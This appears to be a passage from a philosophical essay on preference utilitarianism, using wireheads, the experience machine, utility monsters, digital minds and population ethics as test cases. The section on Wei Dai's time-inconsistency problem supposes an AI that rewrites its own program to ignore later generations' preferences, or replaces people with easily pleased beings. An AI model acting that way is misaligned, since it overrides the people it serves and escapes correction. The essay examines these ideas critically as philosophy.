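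This is an improvement, but the Nazi's ideal still counts at +100. With two such Nazis and one victim, the total would be 200 − 120 = +80. Hare thought a fanatic's ideal would usually turn out to depend on a mistake about facts or logic. If it didn't, he was prepared to weigh it equally with other preferences.

Hare could have avoided this result by excluding external preferences, but he was reluctant to. *Logic, Facts and Representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 1993) describes why. Hare set these preferences aside provisionally, because counting them led to conclusions that most people find unacceptable. But nothing in Conditional Reflection seems to limit it to wishes about one's own experiences. He would also lose his reply to the fanatic if he excluded ideals, since that reply depends on weighing the Nazi's ideal against everything else. So he still believed that "a full account of the matter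 would assign weight to all preferences", though he admitted he didn't yet have one.

Mane Hajdin suggested in 1990 that Hare's method by itself excludes external preferences. Suppose a man wants there to be no wireheads anywhere, but he will never find out whether there are any. If I imagine being him with his wish satisfied, and then with it frustrated, the two situations feel the same, so I have no reason to prefer either. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that felt frustration can matter without being the only thing that matters. The man wants there to be no wireheads, which is different from wanting to feel as if there were none. Hajdin's argument also seems to imply that a dying man's wishes give us no reason to keep a promise to him after his death.

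If we count every preference, people who will never meet the wireheads in Case A could endanger them. A thousand wireheads who each want the current at a strength of 3 have a total preference strength of 3,000. If a million people each prefer, at a strength of only 0.01, that the colony didn't exist, their total is 10,000. Crude wireheads can't endanger us in this way, because they have no wishes about how we live, but a missionary colony with enough members could.

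### Preferences that would survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. On his account, a desire is irrational if this would extinguish it. Such desires are ignored because satisfying them often doesn't benefit the person who has them. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of someone who wants to spend a winter holiday in southern Sweden only because he expects to go cross-country skiing, although it seldom snows there. Hare accepted the test, and said he would count even bizarre preferences that passed it because "they are important to the people who have them".

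Nobody knows all the facts, so we can rarely be sure which desires a fully informed person would keep. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests counting the desires we have reason to think the person would keep if they made full use of our own well-supported beliefs. This is easier to apply, but it means judging one side's wishes by the other side's beliefs.

Another difficulty is that people may never acquire the preferences they would have if they knew more. Peter Sandøe's example is a group of people in Denmark who refuse to give blood because they fear catching AIDS. They would be willing if they understood how donation works, but some of them will never understand it. We surely shouldn't take their blood on the grounds that they would have agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a sensible limit. People may want us to discount preferences they hold only out of ignorance, but perhaps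 not where they expect to decide for themselves. On that view, we might book the skier a holiday further north, but we should let people who are afraid of giving blood refuse.

Brandt's test is hard to run on a wirehead. We would have to give it a vivid idea of friendship, music and satisfying work. If it thinks about these with the current on, they may seem dull. If we switch the current off first, it may be too miserable to think clearly, and after a month without the current it may have become a different sort of creature. The result could depend on when we ask, and it isn't obvious which answer should count.

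The wirehead could also use the test against us. Hardly any of us have felt the current, so it could say that we don't know the most important fact about the wire. If vivid knowledge of the pleasure would remove our aversion, then the woman's objection in Case D doesn't count. She can reply that the current would change her rather than inform her, just as a blow to the head might remove a desire without giving her a reason to abandon it. But the wirehead in Case A can make the same reply, because if a hard month off the wire made it prefer ordinary life, the month might have changed it without teaching it anything.

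Preferences can also conflict over time. Suppose one of the wireheads was once an ordinary woman who wrote in a letter, "Unplug me after a year, whatever I say then." Under Hare's provisional "requirement of prudence", we shouldn't satisfy a present wish about a later time at the expense of what we will want then, so she would have been imprudent to write the letter. Ingmar Persson objected that it can't be prudent to defer to a later preference if we expect it to rest on a more confused or incomplete view of the facts. The wirehead may have forgotten what it was like to have a sister, but her earlier self could only guess what the current felt like, so Persson's objection doesn't clearly favour either of them.

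### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Some people stop wanting things because they can't have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because they were out of reach, so it seems wrong to use his indifference as a reason for keeping them from him, even though he loses nothing if we look only at his present preferences. Elster distinguishes this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

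Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and the oppression of women. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers but very few of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. He doubts that the widows were healthier, since they had probably learned to expect less. A government that tried only to satisfy preferences would therefore do the least for people who had learned to ask for little. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. Her list of these capabilities includes health, friendship, play and the ability to plan one's own life.

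The wirehead lacks most of the things on that list. But the fable of the fox doesn't fit Case A well, because the wireheads would refuse to leave even if we offered them a good life outside. A fox that turns down a bowl of grapes isn't consoling itself for being unable to reach them. The wire's effect on its users may be more like a drug's.

Even if a preference is adaptive, that is usually a better reason to give someone new options than to override her. The widows should have had a doctor, but that wouldn't have entitled the doctor to operate without their consent. Nussbaum similarly wants to guarantee people opportunities without forcing them to use them, since a person with plenty of food may still choose to fast. In Case A, this supports keeping a way out available, and perhaps making sure the wireheads can understand the offer, much more than it supports disconnecting them.

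A wirehead could say that we are the ones with sour grapes. No human has ever been able to avoid boredom, grief and ageing, and perhaps that is why we often say they give life its depth. If our aversion to artificial bliss is mostly attachment to what we are used to, it should weaken when we imagine being used to something else.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have tested a similar case with Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, so you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to connect, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his 1989 version asks more directly about connecting for the rest of your life.

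Hare discussed a similar device, J. J. C. Smart's pleasure machine, which would give people illusory but enjoyable experiences. He thought it an advantage of his own theory that it wasn't "formulated in terms of pleasure", because he could then consider whether we would prefer the machine to our normal pursuits. Our aversion to the machine counts because it is our preference, and we needn't prove that reality is valuable in itself. But the wirehead's preference for the machine counts for the same reason. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists and not for desire-based theories. If getting what you want makes your life go well, anyone who wants to be in the machine would be better off there, which many people find hard to accept.

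De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked participants to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along because of a mix-up. An official tells them, in the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing about their real life chose to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

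De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational tendency to prefer things as they are. His samples were small. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, puts them at 24 students per version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13%, which exaggerates the effect, since people have an obvious reason not to choose prison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the question makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

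Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Participants had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society. According to Rowland, 54.5% of 82 people chose the machine for Boris, while 16% of 79 people said they would connect themselves in Nozick's original version.

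In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers attributes 12 points of this roughly 40-point difference to neutralising the status quo and another 12 to choosing for a stranger. The other 16 came from removing irrelevant factors, which might include the worry that the machine would break down. So status quo bias seems to explain less than a third of the difference. Weijers concludes that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

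Rowland noticed that Boris would have much more fun in the machine, so people might choose it for him even if they also valued reality. He changed the story to make both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose the real one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism of the design is fair, but Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result is good evidence that most people prefer reality when both lives are equally happy, but the study didn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for it.

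Later experiments suggest that other people matter more to us than reality itself. In the 2018 study, 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. The figure was 68% in another group of 101, who imagined that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill. The share choosing pleasure was 29% with the machine and 53% with the pill, perhaps because someone who takes a pill can still see the real world and talk to real friends.

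All these options leave people with much more than a wirehead has. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) objects that Nozick's machine offers a rich life in which people might still pursue truth or beauty. She tested responses to a machine that offers only pure pleasure, and people widely rejected it. So our aversion to the wire may be more than a general dislike of artificial happiness. But people who imagined having always lived on pure pleasure might refuse to give it up, just as De Brigard's participants often refused to leave their machine.

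Even perfect experiments of this kind couldn't establish which preferences should count. Preferring what we already have isn't always a mistake. A woman who wouldn't exchange her sister for a kinder one is attached to the status quo, but few would call her irrational. And if we discounted our aversion to the wire because we are used to life without it, we would also have to discount the wireheads' refusal to leave in Case A, since they are used to life on the wire.

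Surveys also measure how common a preference is, not how much weight it deserves. If 84% of people would refuse Nozick's machine, that gives us no reason to ignore the other 16%'s preferences about their own lives. A survey of the colony would presumably find unanimous support for the wire, but this wouldn't entitle the wireheads to connect the woman. The participants in Weijers's and Rowland's studies judged which life was best for Boris, not whether anyone could put him in the machine if he refused.

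## Comparing and adding the preferences of unlike minds

Even when we know which preferences count, we can't add them up unless we measure their strengths on the same scale. In the power-supply case, the woman's preference of +8 lost to three wireheads at −3 each, because the sum was −1. If those numbers overstate the wireheads' preferences and we scale them down by a third, each wirehead opposes her at −2, the sum is +2, and she keeps the supply. Even a much smaller correction would reverse the verdict, since the sum is positive whenever each wirehead's strength is below 2⅔.

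The correction doesn't change how anyone ranks the outcomes or which gambles they would accept. Economists often use gambles to measure strength of preference, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. If a wirehead is indifferent between a certain one-hour power cut and a 10% risk of losing its current for good, then losing the current is ten times as bad for it as the power cut. Multiplying both figures by two thirds doesn't change that ratio. As Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the strength of a preference in this sense is meaningful only relative to the same agent's other preferences. To compare two agents, we need further information.

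Here we need to compare gains with losses. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Donald, who donates $5 so that a child in a malarial region can have a mosquito net. Donald loses far less well-being than the child can expect to gain. We can judge this without knowing which of them is better off overall, which a utilitarian doesn't need to know. By contrast, Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that if a theory like Rawls's measures how people are doing by their utility, applying it requires comparing overall levels to find out who is worst off.

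So utilitarians aren't the only ones with this problem. Scanlon's test also requires us to compare one person's burden with another's. Gauthier's bargainers avoid the problem by comparing percentages, but they leave out anyone who has nothing to offer.

### An equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi treated moral judgment as a choice under risk. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", he imagines someone who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire. This is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he must choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in whichever society he chose. If the people in those positions have utilities U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ, a rational chooser will maximise

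(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

which is the average utility of everyone in the society.

Persson used this device to repair Hare's argument and got an average of −1/4 for letting the woman have the power supply. With the rescaled figures, the average is +1/2. The equal chance makes the chooser impartial but doesn't provide the scale.

Harsanyi also gives a more formal argument, which assumes that people's personal and moral preferences are rational, and that we should morally prefer one outcome to another if somebody prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. He proves that our moral preferences must then follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, in which every weight is positive. These assumptions would let us give each wirehead a weight of two thirds. Harsanyi adds a requirement of equal treatment to make the weights equal, but equal weights have no definite meaning until the utilities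 are in the same units.

To find the units, Harsanyi relies on "imaginative empathy", in which we imagine being in another person's place, with their tastes, upbringing and psychological make-up, and ask how satisfied we would be. This method assumes that people's basic reactions are much the same once we have allowed for such differences. Harsanyi admits that we can't test this assumption, because we have no direct access to anyone else's feelings. But we also rely on it when we believe that other people aren't mindless robots, and he thinks it illogical to accept it for that belief but reject it for comparing people's satisfaction.

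That is a good answer to someone who doubts that we can compare two ordinary people. It helps less with the wirehead, because we don't know how similar its reactions are to ours. Our pleasures fade with boredom and repetition, but the wirehead's may never fade. Harsanyi acknowledged a similar difficulty with people who claim to love some very esoteric abstract art, since he might have no way to tell whether they enjoyed it intensely or were deceiving themselves. He thought that few important decisions depended on such difficult comparisons, but any decision that weighs a wirehead's interests against ours depends on one.

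### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi also argued that, if we knew enough, we would all make the same comparisons. His argument uses extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person, with that person's tastes, in a particular situation. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena might also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. She can't become Laurence, but that doesn't make the preference incoherent, since someone who is ill can prefer to be well while knowing that she won't recover.

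If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to rank all possible lives, and preferences about gambles between lives would provide the common units. Harsanyi's argument that we do all have the same ones runs roughly as follows:

1. People's preferences differ because of causes such as their genes, education and experience.
2. The psychological laws that lead from these causes to preferences are the same for everyone.
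3. We can describe a life so fully that the description includes all the causes of the person's preferences.
4. Once we have done this, nothing is left that could make two people rank the lives differently.
5. So everyone has the same extended preferences.

Harsanyi writes the result as V(A, R), the utility that a person with characteristics R gets from situation A. The function V is the same for everyone. We know very little about V, so he expects our comparisons to contain mistakes, but he denies that this makes them meaningless.

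Broome (1993) states his objection in the title of his paper, *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. He imagines that your preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on your age (t), so that you care more about comfort as you get older. We could represent them with the formula

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

We could also multiply this by 100/t to get

W = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

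At any given age, U and W agree about every choice between comfort and excitement. But suppose you have 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and we use base-10 logarithms.

| Age | U | W |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 3 |

U rises with age and W falls, though both represent the same preferences. Neither shows whether you would rather be 25 or 50, because age appears in the formulas only as a cause of what you want.

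Harsanyi's V has the same limitation. It can represent how a wirehead ranks its possible situations and how the woman ranks hers. But we could multiply all the wirehead's figures by two thirds without misdescribing its preferences or what caused them, so V doesn't show whose loss is greater.

The mistake is in step 4. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values and working conditions than a financial adviser with an adviser's. He expects the adviser to prefer the opposite. Even if his description of her life includes everything that led her to value money, his own history still influences how he compares the two lives. Likewise, the woman could know everything that made the wirehead what it is and still much prefer to be herself.

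Broome finds another argument mixed in with this one. If I took on every characteristic of a wirehead, nothing would remain of my personality, so that life would be as good for me as it is for the wirehead. How good it would be must therefore be the same for anyone who imagines living it. Broome accepts this, but not that everyone's preferences must therefore agree. The wirehead's life can't be good for the wirehead just because I would like to have it. And if the goodness of a life doesn't depend on preferences, well-informed people might still give different weights to knowledge and luxury without any of them being wrong.

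Greaves and Lederman ask whether extended preferences could remain the basis for comparisons if we also hold that beings are better off when they get what they prefer for themselves. They consider correcting people's preferences only for inconsistency and factual mistakes. The woman might then prefer that, if she were the wirehead, someone would disconnect her, although the wirehead wants to stay connected. Such disagreements can make the ranking of lives circular. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer a warm year to a cold one for themselves. But everyone, including Ann and Bob, would rather be Ann in a cold year than Bob in a warm one, and would rather be Bob in a cold year than Ann in a warm one. If we respect all these preferences, Ann's warm year is better than her cold year, which is better than Bob's warm year, which is better than his cold year, which is better than Ann's warm year.

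We could rule out such cases by requiring that rational, informed people never rank lives contrary to how good they are. But then if two such people had opposite preferences between two lives, neither life could be better than the other, and they couldn't be equally good. In a large population someone will nearly always disagree, so we could hardly ever compare one person's life with another's.

A stricter theory would require everyone's ideal preferences to match the facts about which lives are better. Everyone would then agree, but the theory would be circular, because lives would be better if ideal people preferred them, and people would be ideal partly because they preferred better lives. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, when part of being rational is believing mathematical truths.

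These objections seem decisive against basing comparisons on extended preferences. We may still be able to compare people in other ways, and Broome, Greaves and Lederman don't doubt that we sometimes can.

### Other ways to set the scale

We could instead try to give every being an equal say by rescaling the values each one assigns to outcomes, so that every being's values have the same spread. One way is to set each being's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Another is to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a being's values are spread around their average. Or we could ignore how strong the preferences are and count only an outcome's position in each being's ranking.

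The results can be very different for a wirehead with one overwhelming desire. Suppose a town can divide its electricity in ten ways. The woman ranks all ten, with equal steps between them, and the wirehead cares only whether its current is on. We have to choose between moving the woman down one step and cutting off the wirehead's current.

| Method | Wirehead's loss compared with the woman's |
|---|---|
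| Equal range | 9 times as large |
| Equal variance, if the current is on in five of the ten outcomes | About 5.7 times as large |
| Equal variance, if it is on in nine of the ten | About 9.6 times as large |
| Position in the ranking, with tied outcomes sharing a position | The same |

Equalising the range gives a being with only one desire great influence over whether it gets that one thing. When the current stops, the wirehead loses everything it could lose, whereas the woman's preferences are spread over many things. Equalising the variance has a similar effect, but the size of the loss also depends on which outcomes we list. If more of them leave the current on, losing it counts for more, though the wirehead wants it no more than before. Counting positions, by contrast, gives the wirehead too little weight. It has only two positions, so its desperate wish for the current counts the same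 as the woman's mild preference for her fifth choice over her sixth.

Shulman and Bostrom also object that methods based only on the structure of preferences might give a thermostat as much say as a person. These methods ignore the emotional features we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. One could instead weight preferences by bargaining power, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

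A more natural idea is to compare how strongly beings feel their desires. Greaves and Lederman suggest that there may be basic facts about strength of desire that hold across people. For example, we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. On this view, the wirehead's desire gets a lot of weight if it is intense, but not just because it is the wirehead's only desire, since a being could want only one thing and want it weakly. This view fits our ordinary judgments best, though we have no reliable way to measure strength of desire in an unfamiliar mind.

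We may have to rely on rough comparisons. Broome doubts that every pair of lives has an objective ranking, and *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) proposes a mathematical model in which some comparisons have no answer. Suppose we know only that each wirehead's opposition to the woman has a strength between 2 and 4. Her +8 then gives a sum between −4 and +2, so we can't say who should have the power supply. But if she wanted it only for a garden fountain, at a strength of +5, the sum would be between −7 and −1, and the wireheads should clearly have it.

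### Utility monsters

Even with a reliable scale for comparing preferences, adding them up could produce alarming results. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines "utility monsters", who always gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to imply that we should all sacrifice ourselves to them.

*LessWrong*'s *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* explains why the usual utilitarian argument for sharing doesn't prevent this. Utilitarians tend to favour equality because each extra loaf of bread does a person less good than the last, but a utility monster's gains don't shrink. If an ordinary person gains 10 from the first loaf, 5 from the second and 2 from the third, while the monster gains 11 from every loaf, utilitarians should give the monster all the bread.

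Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that we can even dimly imagine such a being. To outweigh billions of starving people, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. We would be to it as barely conscious creatures are to us, and if we could picture it, we might feel less sure of our right to equality with it. But a monster doesn't need a wonderful life, because what matters to a utilitarian is how much it would gain. If it starts in terrible agony and each loaf of bread relieves a little of it, feeding it seems much less outrageous, though letting everyone else starve for its sake is still hard to accept.

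Parfit thinks the more serious monster is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Ten billion lives worth 100 units each total one trillion units, while two trillion lives worth one unit each total two trillion. If the better outcome is the one with the larger total, the second population is better. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion. We can easily imagine a life that is barely worth living, so we only have to imagine a great many of them.

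Similar arithmetic applies to beings that already exist, though whether we should create such a population is a separate question. A million wireheads who each wanted the power supply at a strength of only 0.00001 would together outweigh the woman by 10 to 8. Giving each being an equal say wouldn't help her, because it would increase the weight of the wireheads' faint desires.

### Digital minds

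Shulman and Bostrom argue that future digital minds could outweigh us both individually and through their numbers. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A being with higher moral standing than ours would be a "super-patient", but their argument doesn't depend on this more controversial possibility. They list nine ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries, several of which would also apply to wireheads.

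Digital minds might have much more intense pleasures than we do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers could create minds whose pleasures were as strong as our worst torments, and leave out the boredom and tolerance that make our pleasures fade.

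Digital minds might also get more from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. They might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Some might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. But a being with that preference already has what it wants, so it has no claim on our electricity. If easily satisfied preferences are a reason for anything, they are more a reason to create such beings than to give them resources once they exist.

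Reproduction may be the most troubling possibility, because computers can copy software quickly and exactly. A few minds could become a huge population within a fraction of a human lifetime, and would keep multiplying until they ran out of hardware or some other resource. Owners might also delete older minds to make room for newer ones, and vast numbers of short-lived minds could then have strong claims to longer lives.

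Which of these possibilities matter depends on the theory of well-being. Intense pleasure matters most to a hedonist, but a low cost of living matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral standing. The argument is therefore harder to dismiss than Nozick's, which depends on a single unimaginable creature.

### Equal consideration, shares and votes

Giving everyone's interests equal consideration can mean giving some more than others. Suppose the woman needs five units of electricity a day, a wirehead needs one, and six units are available. Equal shares would leave the woman two units short and give the wirehead two that it can't use. Harsanyi (1985) holds that only equal consideration of interests has value in itself for a utilitarian, and that economic equality is valuable because people gain less from each further increase in wealth.

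Another method is to give each agent an equal vote. Voting needs no common scale, but it allows a majority with weak preferences to defeat a minority with very strong ones. If the woman and the three wireheads voted on the power supply, she would lose three to one, even if her preference was strong enough to outweigh theirs.

Fast reproduction by digital minds would cause problems for equal shares and equal votes, even for people who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. As the digital population grew, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tried to give everyone equal benefits, most of the money would go to the minds that were cheapest to support. Digital minds could also become an overwhelming majority of voters and take control of taxation and property law.

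A non-utilitarian can reply that nobody has to hand over everything they own to whoever would benefit most. Nozick himself thought that people are separate individuals whom the state may not sacrifice for the benefit of others. This view protects what people already own, but it doesn't protect their access to public aid or unclaimed natural resources, and a digital mind might have a stronger claim to those than they do.

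Scanlon's test would protect the woman from the million wireheads with faint desires, because it doesn't add complaints together. But a single being with an enormous amount at stake could still have a stronger complaint than any one of us. The test therefore handles Parfit's monster much better than Nozick's.

We could also argue that humans are entitled to favour other humans, as states now favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups and abusing animals. If we may favour humans because we share a community with them, the same reason could apply to digital minds that work alongside us, perhaps more strongly than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

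A better reply might be to guarantee every being a decent minimum before anyone receives more. An ecstatic monster then couldn't take the bread that others need to survive. But if there were too many beings, there might not be enough for everyone's minimum, so this reply also needs a limit on how fast they multiply. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such limits by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably require them to show first that they could support the children. If people could copy themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with all their copies.

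## Populations whose preferences depend on our choice

Adding up preferences is easiest when it is already settled which beings will exist and what each of them wants, but some acts change this. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), a collection of philosophical essays, includes a symposium on acts that determine which preferences will exist as well as whether they are satisfied. The problem arises when a couple considers having a child and, on a far larger scale, when someone chooses between a future of people like us and a future of wireheads.

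### Wireheads who will exist anyway

In Case B, what the future wireheads want doesn't depend on whether we save the fuel or burn it. They are like distant strangers whom we will never meet. If the golden rule requires us to consider those strangers' wishes, it also requires us to consider the wireheads'. We would want earlier generations to have considered our wishes, including those they would have found silly.

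Some views about whose preferences matter leave the wireheads out. Presentists count only those who exist at the time of the decision, so the wireheads get no fuel unless somebody alive today cares about them. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. This seems to include the wireheads, but Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who is born. If we ration fuel for two centuries, people will live in different places, meet different partners and have children at different times. The wireheads who exist after rationing might be different individuals from those who would have existed without it. If so, a strict necessitarian would have to ignore them all. It is hard to believe that our reason to save the fuel depends on whether they are the same individuals, since wireheads who want it will exist under either policy.

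Suppose, however, that we could redesign the future wireheads to be content with half the electric current. We could then burn more of the fuel and still give them everything they wanted. Few people would object, because no wirehead would miss the other half. But if we may satisfy future beings by changing what they will want, we could do the same on a much larger scale.

### The time inconsistency problem

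Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* presents a dilemma about whose preferences an AI should count. As we saw in the first section, an AI that adds up the satisfaction of everyone who exists in a possible history of the world might replace us with beings who are easier to please. Dai considers the obvious remedy of counting only the people who exist when the AI decides. New beings then add nothing to the total, however satisfied they are.

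If an AI serves whoever is alive at the time, its aims change as people die and others are born. Suppose ten people alive today want to keep a forest, and in fifty years their thirty successors will want to clear it. Today the AI should plan to keep the forest permanently, but in fifty years it should clear it. If the AI can foresee this and rewrite its own program, it has a reason to make itself permanently ignore the successors' preferences, because that would better serve the people who count today. Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want one arbitrary generation's preferences to determine the whole future of the universe.

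| Whose preferences the AI counts | Does it gain by creating beings who are easy to please? | What happens to people born later? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who exists in the resulting history | Yes | They count fully |
| Everyone alive at the time of each decision | No | They count once they exist, so the AI's aims shift |
| Everyone alive on one fixed date | No | They never count |

A commenter replied that only a badly written program would rewrite itself in this way. If the AI's goal is to serve whoever is alive at each moment, freezing the list of people it serves would make it worse at that. That seems right, but the AI would also do better if the people alive later were easy to please, so the original problem remains.

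Another commenter worried less about relying on people who exist now, because many of them care about future people. Like Rawls's assumption that people care about their descendants, this argument helps our grandchildren more than it helps the wireheads in Case B.

Dai also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting everyone's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will. If we gave every logically possible set of preferences the same weight, they would cancel out, since for every possible being who wants to keep the forest, there is another who wants it gone. We would have to give some possible beings more weight than others, and Dai doesn't know how to choose the weights.

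### Hare's argument from being glad to exist

Hare thought that possible people could count. Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, argues from the gladness that most of us feel about being alive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. A difference of tense can't matter morally, so we should also do to others as we wish they had done to us.
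3. It doesn't matter either whether they actually did it, so we should do to others what we are glad that others did to us.
4. I am glad that my parents conceived me and that nobody ended the pregnancy.
5. So, other things being equal, I should bring into existence others who would be glad to exist.

The argument also applies to people who aren't glad to be alive. According to Hare, even they wish that nobody would have aborted them if they had been going to be glad to be alive.

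The argument doesn't require the new person to resemble us in other ways. Michael Tooley imagined a drug that would cause an embryo kitten to develop a human mind, and he thought we would have no duty to let such a kitten develop. Hare answers that if he discovered he had started life as one of these kittens, he would still be glad that nobody had aborted him. A contented wirehead could likewise be glad that someone built its machine. So if the argument works, it gives us a reason to create wireheads and gives wireheads a reason to create people like us.

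We can't create everyone. To choose between possible children, Hare asks us to imagine having to be each of them "by turns in random order", with no life on the turns of those we don't create. Suppose a pregnancy has an 80% chance of producing a healthy child, while ending it would give a later child a 30% chance of existing. Other things being equal, we should continue the pregnancy, because that gives us a better chance of living. But if the first child would be miserable and the second would almost certainly exist and be happy, we should choose the second. Hare would stop adding people to the population when the burdens they placed on others outweighed what they gained. He says this gives the same results as classical utilitarianism, so he also has to face Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

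Step 3 is doubtful because we can be glad that someone did something without thinking that people ought to do such things. A woman whose parents met through an affair may be glad they had it. Hare can say that the harm to the betrayed spouses outweighs the reason to create her, but it isn't clear that her gladness gives anyone even a weak reason to have affairs. Being glad afterwards may express only relief at how things turned out, whereas wishing for something beforehand expresses a view about what people should do.

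The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what exactly we are glad about when we are glad that someone exists. If I am glad that the world contains a life of this kind, perhaps I should want it to contain more of them. But Hare also thinks that Jane Doe is glad that she exists rather than somebody else equally fortunate. It is less clear that, when she imagines being Dick Hare, she would be especially glad that he exists rather than someone just as happy.

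A more basic objection is that someone we never create has no wishes for us to consider. Hare replies that it would be strange if performing an act made it impossible for that act to be wrong. He imagines that we release enough radioactive material to make everyone sterile. He thinks that a slightly smaller release, which halved the next generation, would have done badly by that generation, so it would be odd to say that the larger release didn't because nobody was born. He also points out that churchgoers thank God for creating them, so it must make sense to say that God would have done less well by them if he hadn't.

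Neither example is decisive. Sterilising everyone would be a terrible thing to do to living people who want children, and that may explain most of our reaction. Gratitude for a gift doesn't imply that anyone would have had a complaint without it. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2015) ask in *The Value of Existence* whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. One possible answer is that existing can be better for her even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for her, since she wouldn't have been there to be worse off. If so, we could benefit people by creating them, even though failing to create them would harm no one.

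Hare returned to the subject in "Preferences of Possible People", in the Fehige and Wessels symposium. If his argument succeeds, the golden rule itself requires us, in Case C, to prefer whichever population would have more to be glad about. The version of the rule we adopted earlier doesn't require this, because a being who will never exist has no wishes.

### A hundred people or a hundred wireheads

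To see what the views imply about Case C, suppose that each of the two possible populations would contain 100 individuals, each with ten equally strong preferences. Each person like us would satisfy six of their preferences, and each wirehead would satisfy all ten. We could also create nobody.

| What the view counts | People like us | Wireheads | Nobody | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | Wireheads |
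| Satisfied minus frustrated preferences | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | Wireheads |
| Only frustrated preferences (antifrustrationism) | 400 | 0 | 0 | Wireheads or nobody |
| Only those alive now (presentism), or those who will exist either way (necessitarianism) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Whatever those who count prefer |
| Only those who do or will exist (actualism) | 600, if we create them | 1,000, if we create them | 0 | It depends on what we do |

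Hare's method of living every life in turn gives the same result as the first row. We would have 200 turns, 100 of them blank. Choosing the wireheads would satisfy 1,000 preferences, compared with only 600 if we chose people like us.

These totals may overcount the wireheads' preferences. A being that wants nothing but the current may have only one preference, in which case the wireheads' total would be 100 and people like us would win easily. A utilitarian can answer that the wirehead's one preference might be ten times as strong as any of ours, but we would then have to compare the strength of preferences across very different minds, which is difficult.

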